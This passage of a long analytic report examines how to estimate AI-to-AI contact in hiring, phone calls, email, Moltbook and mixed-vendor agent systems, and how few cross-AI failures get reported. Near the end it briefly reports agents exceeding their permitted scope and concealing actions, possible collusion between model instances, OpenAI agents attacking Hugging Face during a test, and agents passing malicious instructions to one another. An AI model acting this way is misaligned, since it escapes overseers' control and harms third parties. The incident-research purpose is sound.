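Li checked his method using a 44-hour shutdown, after which every owner had to log their agent in again. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, which fits the idea that irregular accounts have attentive owners. The check is valid only if the calculation leaves out the shutdown. If the 44-hour gap were included, an agent that posted exactly every four hours, ten times before the shutdown and ten times after, would score about 1.5 and appear to have a person behind it.

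*When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) gives a much lower estimate for nearly the same period, with 15% to 20% of active posters under some human steering. This estimate relies on posting patterns and profile disclosures, so it would miss many owners who didn't disclose their role. The true share could lie anywhere between the two estimates, and it depends on what counts as steering. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. If writing those files counts as steering, people steered every account, including the perfectly regular ones.

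A comment on another AI's post counts as an AI-to-AI interaction even if an owner told the agent to comment, provided the agent read the post and wrote the reply, but not if the owner wrote the comment and sent it through the agent's account. Researchers can't distinguish these two cases from post timing.

A few operators can also distort the total. Li found that four accounts, posting within a second of one another, had written 32% of the comments in his data. After the site intervened, their share of activity fell to 0.5%.

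### Moltbook after its sale to Meta

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026 and hired its two founders, according to the Associated Press's *Meta to acquire Moltbook, the social network for AI agents* (2026). The Hans India's *Meta Acquires AI-Only Social Platform Moltbook to Boost Agentic AI Ambitions* reports that a Meta executive said at the time that existing users would keep their access for now.

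The site was still running on 1 October, when the Brazilian magazine Exame collected data for *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026). The site claimed 2.92 million registered agents, up from 2.45 million in early February, but had verified human owners for only 7.3% of them. Far fewer agents had ever been active. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed over 4 million posts and found about 185,000 active agents, only 6% more than Ayan had found by the end of March in a little over half as many posts.

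In Exame's samples, the share of posts that mentioned consciousness or existence fell from 5.4% in the site's first phase to 1.1% between June and September, while the share about building agents rose from 15.7% to 27.6%. The ten busiest accounts wrote 52% of the recent posts, up from 6% at the start. One operator who switched off a few agents could now change the site's monthly total more than thousands of ordinary members could.

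## Estimating contact when only one side is visible

Code review records on GitHub often name an AI on each side, but most exchanges leave no such record. When a job applicant pastes a letter from ChatGPT into an employer's web form, the employer sees only the applicant's name, and the applicant doesn't learn whether a person or a model read the letter. Exchanges between shopping agents and shops' chatbots, or between AI callers and AI receptionists, are just as hard to count, as are emails that one program drafts and another summarises. Researchers can often survey one side or the other. They then have to use the share of exchanges with an AI on each side to estimate how many had an AI on both.

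The job letter counts as AI-to-AI interaction because one model wrote it for this employer and another acts on it. A CV that a model polished once and the applicant sent to 200 employers is closer to the AI-written product page, which doesn't count. Surveys rarely separate tailored letters from reused CVs.

### How two shares combine

Suppose applicants wrote 60 of 100 job applications with AI, and employers screen 50 of the 100 with AI. These assumed shares are p = 0.6 for senders and q = 0.5 for receivers.

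If employers' use of AI is independent of applicants' use, AI screens half of the AI-written applications, just as it screens half of the others. The two-sided share is then half of 60%, or 30%, which is p × q.

The share can't exceed 50%, because the overlap between two groups is never larger than the smaller group. To find the minimum, keep the groups as far apart as possible. The 40 applications that people wrote without AI can absorb 40 of the 50 AI screenings, but the other ten must fall on AI-written applications. If the two shares add up to 100% or less, the groups can avoid each other completely and the minimum is zero. In general:

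max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ two-sided share ≤ min(p, q)

Here the limits are 10% and 50%. They hold regardless of who applies to which employer, but only if p and q are shares of the same set of applications. Surveys usually give shares of applicants and shares of employers instead.

### Hiring

Kogod School of Business' *Student Concerns About AI Tempering Their Use of It in Job Search* (2026) reports that 33% of the graduating seniors who responded to a US survey had used AI in their job search. Of those, 64.8% had used it for a cover letter and 61.6% for a CV, so between 21% and 33% of all respondents had used it for at least one of the two. Gartner's *Just 26% of Job Applicants Trust AI Will Fairly Evaluate Them* (2025) points to a similar level. It reports that 39% of candidates used AI when applying in late 2024, and that 54% of those used it for CV text. Prospects' *1 in 5 graduates apply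 for more than 100 jobs* (2026), a British survey of 5,000 students and graduates, reports that a higher share, 46%, had used AI to write a CV or cover letter.

Estimates for employers differ much more. SHRM, an American association of HR professionals, found in December 2025 that 27% of organisations used AI in recruiting. In Ulster University's survey of graduate recruitment, only 4% of employers did. In Resume Genius' *2026 Hiring Trends Report* (2026), 58% of the American hiring managers surveyed said they used AI to screen applications, up from 35% a year earlier.

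The highest applicant figure comes from HireVue, which sells hiring software. HireVue found that 71% of candidates use AI to write CVs, according to Allwork.Space's *AI Now Sits on Both Sides of Hiring, Global Survey Finds* (2026).

| Applicants (p) | Employers (q) | Two-sided share at random | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, assumed | 50%, assumed | 30% | 10% to 50% |
| 46%, Prospects | 4%, Ulster University | 2% | 0% to 4% |
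| 21% to 33%, Kogod School of Business | 27%, SHRM | 6% to 9% | 0% to 27% |
| 71%, HireVue | 58%, Resume Genius | 41% | 29% to 58% |

The third row is probably the best guide to the United States, because SHRM surveyed HR staff in organisations of every size and has no screening product to promote. Recruiters process about 291 applications for each hire (Axios, 2026). If 6% to 9% of applications have an AI on both sides, that would be about 17 to 26 per hire. But the true figure could be several times higher or close to zero, and most of the uncertainty comes from the employer side.

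"Using AI in recruiting" can mean many things. SHRM lists writing job adverts and scheduling interviews among the common uses, along with screening CVs, so fewer than 27% may screen with AI. HireVue also found that 77% of HR teams regularly use AI in hiring, but this includes teams that only draft adverts with it. The figure therefore can't be combined with HireVue's 71% for candidates to conclude that at least 48% of applications have AI on both sides.

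Some employers automate selection without AI. ISE's *How are employers using AI in early careers recruitment?* (2025), a survey of British graduate employers, separates AI from systems that follow preset rules. It found full automation in 57% of numerical reasoning tests, while AI-only systems were most common in game-based assessments, at 15%. A survey question about "automated screening" that didn't make this distinction would count both kinds of system together.

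Counting people instead of applications has the opposite effect and lowers the estimate. Prospects found that 66% of applicants who sent between 101 and 200 applications used AI to write them, compared with 40% of those who sent 20 or fewer. If 80 people send ten applications each and 20 people send 150 each, with those rates of AI use, AI users are 45% of the people but send 61% of the applications. Counting employers probably lowers the estimate too, because big firms receive more applications and, in SHRM's survey, 60% of the largest organisations used AI somewhere in HR, compared with 33% of small ones.

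### Shopping

For shopping, Packer found that agents were 0.35% of visitors once bots were excluded. If 30% of those agents came to sites with an AI chatbot, which is purely an assumption, the two-sided share would be 0.35% × 30%, or about 0.1%. Changing that assumption could move the share anywhere from zero to 0.35%.

The assumed 30% matters little here, because even if every site had a chatbot, at most 0.35% of visits could bring an agent and a chatbot together. The overlap can't exceed the smaller share, so a tiny share leaves only a narrow range of possible values. In hiring, both shares are large enough to leave a wide range.

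The 0.1% estimate probably still overstates actual conversations, because an agent on a site with a chatbot may never open the chat window. If one in ten agents did, the share would be about 0.01%. But Packer's figure covers many kinds of site, and agents favour shops. If agents were 1% of visitors to shops, the estimate would rise to 0.3% and the cap to 1%.

### Why pairing is rarely random

Large organisations tend to adopt AI earlier, and they also deal with people and firms that have adopted it. In this invented example, half of all applications go to large employers and half to small ones. The overall shares are still 60% and 50%.

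| Employers | AI-written | AI-screened | Two-sided, if random within the group | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 70% | 90% | 63% | 60% to 70% |
| Small | 50% | 10% | 5% | 0% to 10% |
| All | 60% | 50% | 34% | 30% to 40% |

The two-sided share is 34% instead of 30%, because AI-written applications go disproportionately to employers that screen with AI. The limits also narrow from 10%–50% to 30%–40%. Two surveys that break down their results by the same kinds of employer would be enough to get this improvement, without matching any individual applications.

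Applicants' beliefs about employers may affect pairing less than one would expect. *Students use AI to compete, yet oppose AI assessment* (Rea, 2026), an analysis of the Prospects survey, reports that applicants who thought employers always used AI were much more likely to use it themselves. This would raise the overlap if applicants could tell which employers used AI. But 95% of respondents believed that employers use AI to shortlist, while Rea calls its use in hiring "currently minimal". Because the belief is nearly universal and often wrong, it leads applicants to use AI everywhere, which raises p but does little to match AI-written applications with AI screeners.

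Blocking can push the overlap below the random estimate. If the shops with chatbots also blocked agents, the two-sided share could be zero even if agents and chatbots were both common. Products that interact with themselves, as when Copilot reviews code it wrote, can push the overlap above the estimate.

The outcome also depends on which models are paired. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) presents evidence that models favour CVs they wrote. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, tested a wider range of pairings. Eleven models wrote letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of those models scored the applications. In the worst pairing, about two of every 25 well-qualified candidates lost their place solely because of which model wrote their letter, even though the evaluator also saw their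 CVs. The most favoured writing model had an average advantage of 0.12 points on a ten-point scale when evaluators saw the CV and letter, and 0.45 when they saw only the letter. Because the researchers arranged every pairing, the results can't show how often AI evaluates AI-written applications in real hiring.

### Telephone calls and customer service

If one side is always an AI, the pairing problem disappears because p is 100% and both limits equal q. It is then enough to find out who or what answered. Kumar, Agrawal and Sachdeva (2026) did this in *FEND* for a voice agent that their company, Observe.AI, uses to make calls. They labelled by hand who or what answered in a random sample of 1,000 calls. A person answered 48.1%, voicemail 44.6%, an AI 6.9% and an organisation's automated phone system 0.4%.

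From sampling error alone, the 6.9% has a range of about 5.5% to 8.6%. Excluding calls answered by voicemail or phone systems, an AI answered one call in eight. In 17 of the 69 AI-answered calls, the answering AI used the name the voice agent had just given, so it was clearly responding to what it heard.

All 69 were call screeners, assistants that ask an unknown caller's name and business before deciding whether to put the call through. None was a receptionist, and all appear to come from a single product. The rate applies to one company's call list and could change quickly, because phone makers can switch on screening for many customers at once.

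Ordinary call logs wouldn't have revealed this, since standard detection services report only "human" or "machine" and would have grouped the screeners with voicemail. Kumar and colleagues built a detector that also looks for the short gaps between words typical of synthetic speech. They tested the full system on 501 of the calls, 35 of which had been answered by an AI. It labelled 21 calls as AI-answered and was right about 16. It classed most of the 19 it missed as voicemail. A company that relied on these labels would have reported that AIs answered 4.2% of the calls instead of 7.0%.

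Calls from customers' AI agents to companies are still a small part of the total but growing fast, according to Newmoney's *Η νέα πραγματικότητα στην εξυπηρέτηση πελατών*, a Greek article based on Business Insider's reporting. It describes an insurance claims worker in California who gets several calls a shift from the same law firm's AI agent. Her employer uses an AI system to rate her empathy, and it can mark her down for being unhelpful to the bot. A log of who answered the calls would miss that one AI is rating a person's conversation with another.

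SuperDial has made more than 10 million AI calls to US health insurers on behalf of medical providers. In *SuperDial has made ten million calls between providers and payers* (Business News This Week), the company reports that successful requests took about four minutes per call with an insurer's voice automation and at least 17 with a human representative. SuperDial must have distinguished the two kinds of call to time them, so it could presumably publish the share that automation answered. The announcement doesn't include that share, or how much of the automation is AI rather than old-fashioned phone menus.

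### Email

Email is harder to count because AI use is a matter of degree. A model may have written the whole message or only fixed its commas, and the recipient's mail program may summarise it without being asked. Suppose AI drafts a tenth of messages and summarises a third. If drafting and summarising were independent, AI would do both for about 3% of messages. If they were not, the share could be anywhere from zero to 10%.

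The choice of unit matters more for messages than for calls. A newsletter sent to 10,000 people is one message but 10,000 deliveries, and a model may summarise it for only some readers. A provider that offers both drafting and summarising could count on its own servers how many messages involved both, but only for messages between its own users, and it would miss any draft the sender pasted in from another product.

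### What would narrow the limits

The two-sided share equals p multiplied by the share of AI-written applications that an AI then screens. If auditors could check employers' screening records for a sample of AI-written applications, they could estimate that second share without assuming random pairing. Alternatively, they could sample from all applications and determine whether an AI wrote each one and whether an AI screened it. If the true two-sided share were 12%, a random sample of about 450 applications would give a margin of error of three percentage points. Applications are clustered by employer, so a real study would need a larger sample spread over many firms.

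Disclosure labels would help if someone recorded them. TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI al telefono* reports that since 2 August the EU's AI Act has required an AI that talks with a person to disclose that it is an AI. A call centre could search its transcripts for calls in which both parties said they were AIs. The count would be a minimum, because some systems won't comply. In hiring, a label on the employer's side alone would be useful, because researchers could ask applicants whether they used AI to apply for those jobs.

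Matched logs would be better still. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) uses the internal database of the freelance marketplace Freelancer.com, which records every application, what employers clicked and when. Since April 2023, the site has offered some paying members an AI tool for writing applications, and employers can't see who used it. If a marketplace like this also screened applications with AI, it could directly count the cases where both sides used AI. It would still miss letters that applicants wrote in ChatGPT and applications that employers copied into another model.

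## Finding the share of firms' multi-agent systems that mix vendors

A company that runs several agents is well placed to identify both sides of an exchange between them, because it built or bought each one. Outsiders can't see these exchanges, so they depend on surveys of firms and on what platforms publish about their customers. They would like to know how often a multi-agent system, a set of agents working on a shared task, combines agents from different vendors. This matters because a vendor can test its own agents together before selling them, while agents from different vendors may first interact in the customer's system.

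### Five conditions

A firm has a mixed system only if it uses agents, runs them in production (for real work instead of a trial), puts more than one on the same task, has them act on one another's output, and gets them from different vendors. The table gives invented numbers for 1,000 firms, each with at most one multi-agent system.

| Condition | Firms that meet it and all earlier ones |
|---|---|
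| Uses agents | 800 |
| Runs them in production | 400 |
| Has more than one working on the same task | 120 |
| Those agents act on one another's output | 90 |
| They come from different vendors | 18 |

Here, 18 of the 90 working multi-agent systems (20%) mix vendors, and 1.8% of all firms have a mixed-vendor system. The 1.8% is the product of the five pass rates (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.018). Surveying firms only on whether they use agents would give a figure of 80%, about 44 times as high.

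A question about vendors can also mislead if it doesn't specify that the agents must interact. Suppose 300 of 1,000 firms have a coding agent from one company and a customer-service agent from another, but in most of them the two agents never interact. All 300 could truthfully say they use agents from more than one vendor, and a headline might then report that 30% of firms are "multi-vendor".

Multiplying rates from different surveys doesn't solve the problem, because each rate has to be a share of the firms that met the earlier conditions, and surveys usually report shares of all respondents.

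### What developers say about agents in production

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) describe in unusual detail how developers build working agents. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom described a system in production or a pilot. Every question about these systems was optional, so some results are based on far fewer than 86 answers.

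Sixteen of the 20 teams had fixed the sequence of work in advance. One insurance system looks up a patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and then identifies risks. Pan and colleagues describe this as a single agent completing all three subtasks, but three agents passing on their results could follow the same sequence, so a fixed sequence doesn't show how many agents a system has.

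The survey doesn't show the share of systems that mix vendors either, because the questionnaire had no questions about how many agents a system has or who supplied them. The closest question was about a system's main users, and its options included other AI agents and other software. Five of 67 systems (7.5%) had non-human main users, so at most five mainly served other agents. With so few answers, sampling error alone could put the true share of systems with non-human main users as high as 16%. The question would also miss any system that mainly serves people but consults other agents along the way.

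In 68% of 60 systems, the agent could take at most ten steps before it needed its user's input. Pan and colleagues call this human intervention, although the "user" in the question could be a program. An agent with a ten-step limit can still interact with other AI agents, since consulting one can take a single step. People evaluated the output of 74% of 31 systems, but this figure doesn't show whether they did so before another agent used the output.

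The study therefore can't show what share of firms' multi-agent systems mix vendors. Its sample is also poorly suited to this, because it consists of people who build agents. A firm that connected an agent bought from Salesforce to one bought from SAP might have nobody who builds agents, so the sample could miss it.

### Several models, frameworks or vendors

Pan and colleagues report that 59% of deployed systems combine several models, but this figure counts models rather than vendors. The survey asked for the largest "number of distinct models used together to solve a single logical task". Only 22 developers of deployed systems answered, so even if they were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 39% to 77%.

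The interviews show why a system might need several models, even if it has only one agent. Some teams sent easy subtasks to a small model and hard ones to a more powerful one. Others paired a language model with one that produces speech, or kept an old model running because its replacement would have broken their workflow.

A firm can mix models, agent frameworks or vendors without mixing the other two.

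| Arrangement | Several companies' models | Several frameworks | Several vendors' agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in-house agent that uses a Gemini model for easy questions and a Claude model for hard ones | Yes | No | No |
| Two in-house agents that exchange results, one built with LangGraph and the other with CrewAI, both on the same GPT model | No | Yes | No |
| A Salesforce agent that passes refunds to an SAP agent, both built with the same framework and on the same model | No | No | Yes |

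An exchange between an in-house agent and a bought one also counts as cross-vendor here, because the two agents come from different companies. Someone interested only in commercial products would leave it out.

"Vendor" can also mean the platform an agent is built on. In CIO Dive, Salesforce's Andrew Comstock says that agents from "different vendors and ecosystems" must work together, and he lists Agentforce, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. A firm can build its own agents on any of these, so two agents made by the same in-house team could count as coming from different vendors.

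### Company surveys and platform data

Three companies that sell agents or software for agents published relevant figures between December 2025 and February 2026: Anthropic in *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026* (2025), Databricks in *State of AI Agents* (2026) and Salesforce in *Multi-Agent Adoption to Surge 67% by 2027* (2026).

| Source | Sample | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
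| Anthropic | More than 500 technical leaders | 57% of organisations | Use agents for work with several stages |
| Databricks | Usage data from more than 20,000 customers | 37% of use of its agent-building product in October 2025 | Use of its Supervisor Agent, which coordinates agents and tools |
| Salesforce | 1,050 IT leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, in nine countries | 50% of agents | Work in "isolated silos" instead of a multi-agent system |

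Anthropic's figure doesn't reach the third condition, because one agent can carry out every stage of a job.

Databricks comes closer, but it counts only the use of its own product, Supervisor Agent, as multi-agent. It reports that this use grew by 327% between July 2025, when the product launched, and October. It doesn't give the number of users in either month or say who supplied the agents being coordinated. It also reports that 78% of companies use two or more families of language model, but that would include a company where two departments simply preferred different ones.

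The title of Salesforce's announcement is misleading because the 67% is a projected rise in the number of agents per organisation, from 12 to about 20. An organisation could add eight agents that never interact with other agents.

The finding about isolated agents is more relevant, but Salesforce's announcement doesn't give the wording of the question. MuleSoft (2026), the Salesforce subsidiary behind the report, describes the isolated half as "outside of cohesive multi-agent systems". If respondents saw the word "cohesive", some may have called two agents isolated even though one reads the other's files. The figure is also a share of agents, so it could mean that every firm connects half of its agents or that half of the firms connect all of theirs. Salesforce sells software for connecting agents, so it has an interest in reporting that many are unconnected.

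Salesforce also asked where the agents came from. On average, 36% were ready-made online products, 34% came embedded in business platforms and 30% were built in-house. Many firms therefore probably have agents from several suppliers, but the averages don't show which agents work together.

The answers about protocols are a reason to be cautious about the survey. Asked which protocols they supported or planned to support, 43% of respondents chose the Agent Network Protocol, 40% A2A and 39% MCP. That order is hard to reconcile with the download counts, which were about 23 times as high for MCP's Python kit as for A2A's. Many IT leaders may have been expressing general interest rather than describing what their systems use.

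Estimates for even the first condition vary widely with the definition. Salesforce reports that most or all teams had adopted agents in 83% of organisations, but its definition includes tools that schedule meetings and send follow-ups. Databricks cites a figure, apparently from MIT Technology Review, that only 19% of organisations had deployed agents, "mostly to a limited extent". SiliconANGLE's *Databricks reports finds surge in AI agent adoption despite governance bottlenecks* (2026) changed this to 19% of "audited organizations" having deployed agents at scale, though it rightly warns that Databricks' customer data can't be generalised to all enterprises.

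### Production uses of A2A

Named deployments could at least show that mixed systems exist. The Linux Foundation reports production use in supply chains, financial services, insurance and IT operations, but its announcement gives no call count and doesn't name the organisations involved. It quotes engineers from Cisco, Google and Microsoft, which all supply agent technology, but no customers.

The announcement says organisations use A2A to coordinate systems "across tools, vendors, and environments". This suggests cross-vendor use, but not necessarily contact between companies, and the announcement doesn't distinguish use within one company from use between companies. An insurer could connect a Salesforce agent to an SAP agent on its own network, and both would be working for the insurer. If the insurer's agent asked a garage's agent for a repair quote, the exchange would be between two companies.

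*Google A2A Protocol in 2026* (2026), a post on a developer's blog, ranks claims of adoption by strength. The weakest is a company's logo on a list of supporters, followed by developer kits and then support on cloud platforms. The strongest is a team that keeps using the protocol after its first serious incident. By that standard, A2A's list of more than 150 supporters is weak evidence of adoption. A claim of production use is stronger, but unless the teams are named, readers can't check whether they kept using A2A.

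Salesforce names two customers for its own software for coordinating agents, but doesn't say that either uses A2A. AstraZeneca "will orchestrate internal and external agent actions", so its use is still planned. r.Potential, which advises executives on their workforce, can coordinate Salesforce's agents with "other specialized agents", which would be cross-vendor if those agents come from other vendors. Salesforce gives no volumes for either customer. The connection between WeChat and Huawei's assistant, mentioned earlier, does cross company lines, but it also comes without volumes.

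### How far the evidence narrows the share

None of these sources measures the share of multi-agent systems that mix vendors. The survey results are consistent with any share from 0% to 100%, because every connected agent in Salesforce's sample might work only with agents from its own vendor, or every system might include agents from more than one vendor.

The share of agents that belong to a mixed-vendor system has a tighter limit. Half of agents at large organisations worked in isolation in late 2025, so at most half could have belonged to one. This assumes that IT leaders knew what their agents were doing and understood the question as intended.

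Cross-vendor exchange happens in public code, where about 18% of the agent-written pull requests that had an AI review had one from a different product. That figure can't be used to estimate the share in firms' private systems, because one pairing of products dominates it and anyone can add a reviewer with little effort. Within firms, a low share seems more likely than a high one, because 17 of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed wrote their own software for running agents, and connecting agents from one supplier is usually less work. But those teams all built their agents, while about 70% of the agents in Salesforce's survey were bought or came with other software, so the interviews may not reflect what most firms do.

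### How a firm could count for itself

A firm could get a much better answer from its own records by listing its agents, tracing which outputs feed which agents, and tagging each connection by vendor.

Listing a firm's agents takes several sources. Claude Desktop, Codex and Copilot use configuration files that list the MCP servers they can call. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) points out that such a file is evidence of an installed agent even when the agent isn't running. Running processes can reveal agents that have no installer, such as a short script an employee wrote. Cloud platforms' registries cover agents that never run on an employee's computer.

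For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten AI governance practitioners and experts. Almost all said a firm has to begin with such a list. They also wanted dependency graphs, which show, for example, that agent A sends work to agent B, which calls an outside tool.

A graph drawn from settings shows only which agents could exchange output. To find out which ones do, the firm can number each job and have every agent log that number with what it received, from where, and what it did next. Some exchanges involve no direct call, as when one agent saves a summary in a shared folder and another reads it later, so the firm also needs records of which agents wrote and read its shared files, tickets and emails.

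Canale and Soulis cite a security vendor's finding that 43% of nearly 10,000 developer environments ran two or more AI coding environments. This doesn't show that the agents interact, because a developer may use each one for a different project.

For the last step, the firm should record separately who supplied each agent, which platform it runs on and which model it uses. Network traffic may not identify the model, because services such as OpenRouter resell many companies' models through a single address.

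Suppose an insurer has 12 agents, five of which work alone. Three in-house agents handle claims and pass 40,000 outputs a month to one another over two links. Each month, a Salesforce agent also sends 300 refund requests to an SAP agent, and Copilot reviews 1,500 code changes written by Claude Code. Two of the insurer's three multi-agent systems (67%) mix vendors, as do two of its four links (50%), but only 1,800 of its 41,800 monthly exchanges (4%) are cross-vendor. All three figures are correct, so a firm that publishes one should say whether it counted systems, links or exchanges.

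### What the inventory would miss

Firms often don't know about all of their agents, because employees install or build some without approval. Canale and Soulis wrote a program called Agent Detector to find unapproved agents on Windows computers. It runs every hour and combines evidence from configuration files, installed software, past activity and connections to known AI services.

Canale and Soulis tested Agent Detector five times on one workstation, with 12 agents they had written and a set of ordinary programs. Some of these programs behaved exactly like an agent but contacted a service with no AI. Two simple rules based only on behaviour wrongly flagged all of them as agents. Agent Detector flagged none of them, and it found every agent in most runs. The researchers warn that the test is too small to rank detectors, but it shows that a firm can't list its agents just by looking for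 programs that contact a remote service and run commands.

Timing caused many of the misses. An agent that ran intermittently showed up in only about one scan in three. If each scan had an independent one-in-three chance of finding it, eight hourly scans would all miss it only 4% of the time. But scans made on the hour could all miss an agent that runs for two minutes at half past every hour. Agents that run once and disappear are even harder to find. When an AI service shared a delivery network with other websites, the detector could identify a connection to it only during the one to five minutes that the computer cached the domain name it had looked up.

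The detector also doesn't cover agents that run in the cloud, and it missed those in a Linux system running inside Windows. It reads only the configuration files in a user's own folder, so it misses MCP servers set up for a single project.

Missing agents have a larger effect on the count of links. Canale and Soulis cite a security vendor's estimate that firms' security teams see roughly a third of the AI in their organisation. If each agent had a one-in-three chance of being listed, independently of the others, the list would include both ends of only one link in nine. Tracing would help, because an unlisted agent can appear in the logs of a listed partner. Only the four in nine links with both ends unlisted would then stay hidden.

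The missing links may also bias the vendor share. Agents that employees bring in themselves probably often come from vendors the firm hasn't approved, so mixed links would be harder to find than single-vendor ones. Suppose 20 of a firm's 100 links mix vendors, and the inventory finds 80% of the single-vendor links but only 40% of the mixed ones. It would record 64 single-vendor links and eight mixed ones, and the firm would report that 11% of its links mix vendors, instead of 20%.

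## Whether few reported failures means little contact

Public collections of AI incidents contain hardly any clear cases in which AI systems from different companies caused harm by interacting with each other. Such systems may rarely interact, they may interact often without causing harm, or the harm may go unnoticed. The number of reports alone isn't enough to tell which is true.

### The reporting equation

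A failure has to pass several stages before it appears in a public record, so the expected number of reports is a product:

expected reports = exposure × failure rate × chance of being noticed × chance of being traced × chance of being published

Some of the exchanges that make up the exposure fail. For a failure to be reported, someone has to notice it, work out that an exchange between two AI systems caused it, and publish an account that others can find. The probability of each step applies only to failures that passed the previous one.

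The invented figures below describe three different worlds, each with one expected report.

| World | Exposure | Failure rate | Failures | Noticed | Traced | Published | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little contact | 8,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | 1 |
| Safe contact | 8 million | 1 in 1 million | 8 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | 1 |
| Unseen failures | 8 million | 1 in 1,000 | 8,000 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 | 1 |

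The last world has a thousand times as many failures as the others. Even having no reports would be consistent with all three, because when the expected number of reports is one, the chance of seeing none is about 37%.

### Who favours which explanation

Evidence in *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing companies' AI agents, suggests that few failures are reported because agents have had little contact with each other. The paper collects 62 documented agent failures and sorts them into classes. The class that includes one agent passing a malicious instruction to another has no cases before 2024, which the paper links to multi-agent systems only then beginning to enter production. Packer's finding that agents were one visitor in 500 also fits this explanation.

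Companies that connect their agents to other companies' agents, as Tencent and Huawei are doing, act as if the failure rate is low. They may be right, but incident records are poor evidence for it. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Agent Incident Registry* that people seldom report controls that worked. In 390 of the registry's 487 records, the sources don't mention how any safeguard performed.

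Failures can go unnoticed for weeks. In *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, Bouke (2026) audited 22 incidents in which agents exceeded their permitted scope or tried to. In one, an OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI detected this 54 days later and disclosed it after another 44. Bouke also warns that when agents conceal what they do, the records undercount both successful and blocked attempts.

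*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) focuses on tracing what caused an incident. Incident reports rely largely on public data, which leaves out an agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works) and its browser history. Without these, an investigator may know that an agent made a bad purchase but not that a shop's chatbot misled it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wants independent investigators to have deep access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wants them to find out, among other things, whether different instances of a model colluded.

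Most incidents of harm from AI go unreported, according to a presentation published by NIST, the American standards agency. How many reach the public depends partly on the design of the reporting system. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists seven design choices, including the system's policy goal and who submits reports. Some systems are deliberately confidential. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* describes one run by the non-profit MITRE, where companies can share incidents without making them public.

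Even a cooperative developer and a willing investigator have reasons to withhold information. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) acknowledges that its investigators worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this worry affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They still stand by their conclusions.

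One of those investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. If so, a quiet period afterwards would not be a sign of safety. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb give a similar but milder warning that AI authors and reviewers may share the same weaknesses. Their data can't reveal this because it doesn't record which models were involved or which changes were actually defective.

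### What a clean record can rule out

A run of exchanges without a failure does put a limit on the failure rate. If each of N independent trials fails with probability r, the chance that none fails is (1 − r)^N. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

(1 − r)^N = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/N

If no failures occur in n independent trials, the failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, no failures in 300 trials puts the rate below about 1%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

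The largest public set of cross-product exchanges is the 45,269 agent-written pull requests that another company's or product's AI reviewed. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb didn't look for failures in them, but suppose nobody has reported a serious one, such as an AI reviewer's advice leading an agent to open a security hole. If every serious failure would have led to a report, the rate of serious failures is below 3/45,269, or 0.0066%.

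If only a share c of failures would have led to a report, the absence of reports limits c × r instead of the failure rate r, and the upper limit on r becomes 3/(c × N).

| Chance that a failure leads to a report | Limit on the failure rate | Failures that could have occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 0.0066% | 3 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.066% | 30 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.66% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.6% | 3,000 |

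A one-in-100 chance that a failure gets reported isn't especially pessimistic. That would be the chance if people noticed a fifth of failures, traced a fifth of those to the exchange between AI systems, and published a quarter of the ones they traced. At that rate, about 300 serious failures could have occurred without any being reported.

These limits are also too low because the reviews aren't independent trials. They took place in only 10,345 projects, averaging more than four reviews each. If a project's setup determines whether reviews go wrong there, the number of trials is closer to 10,345, and the limit rises to 0.029% of projects even with perfect reporting.

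The problem is worse if failures depend on which products interact. Thirteen pairings of author and reviewer account for about 95% of the cross-product pairs, and Codex with Copilot alone accounts for 38%. If those two products share a blind spot, later reviews are as likely to miss the flaw as the first. If each pairing counts as one trial, 13 trials with no reported failures would only show that fewer than about 21% of pairings have a serious flaw. Product updates weaken this limit further, because results from last year's version are weak evidence about this year's.

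A test may also record no failures because failure was impossible. Bouke cites a study that recorded no unauthorised tool calls in 840 runs, which by the rule of three puts an upper limit of 0.36% on the rate of such calls. But the test environment blocked the prohibited tools, so no violation could have succeeded however often the agents tried. The limit therefore doesn't apply to a system that would let the call through.

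Code review isn't representative of other kinds of contact between AI agents. The author and reviewer are both supposed to improve the code, automatic tests often check the result, and a maintainer can undo a bad change. A shopping agent and a seller's agent have opposed interests, and a payment may be hard to reverse. None of the 45,269 reviews involved haggling, so we can't use them to put an upper limit on how often haggling agents deceive each other.

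Showing that serious failures are really rare would take many more exchanges. If one failure in 100 led to a report, it would take 300 million independent exchanges with no reports to put the failure rate below one in a million.

### Whether reports rose with exposure

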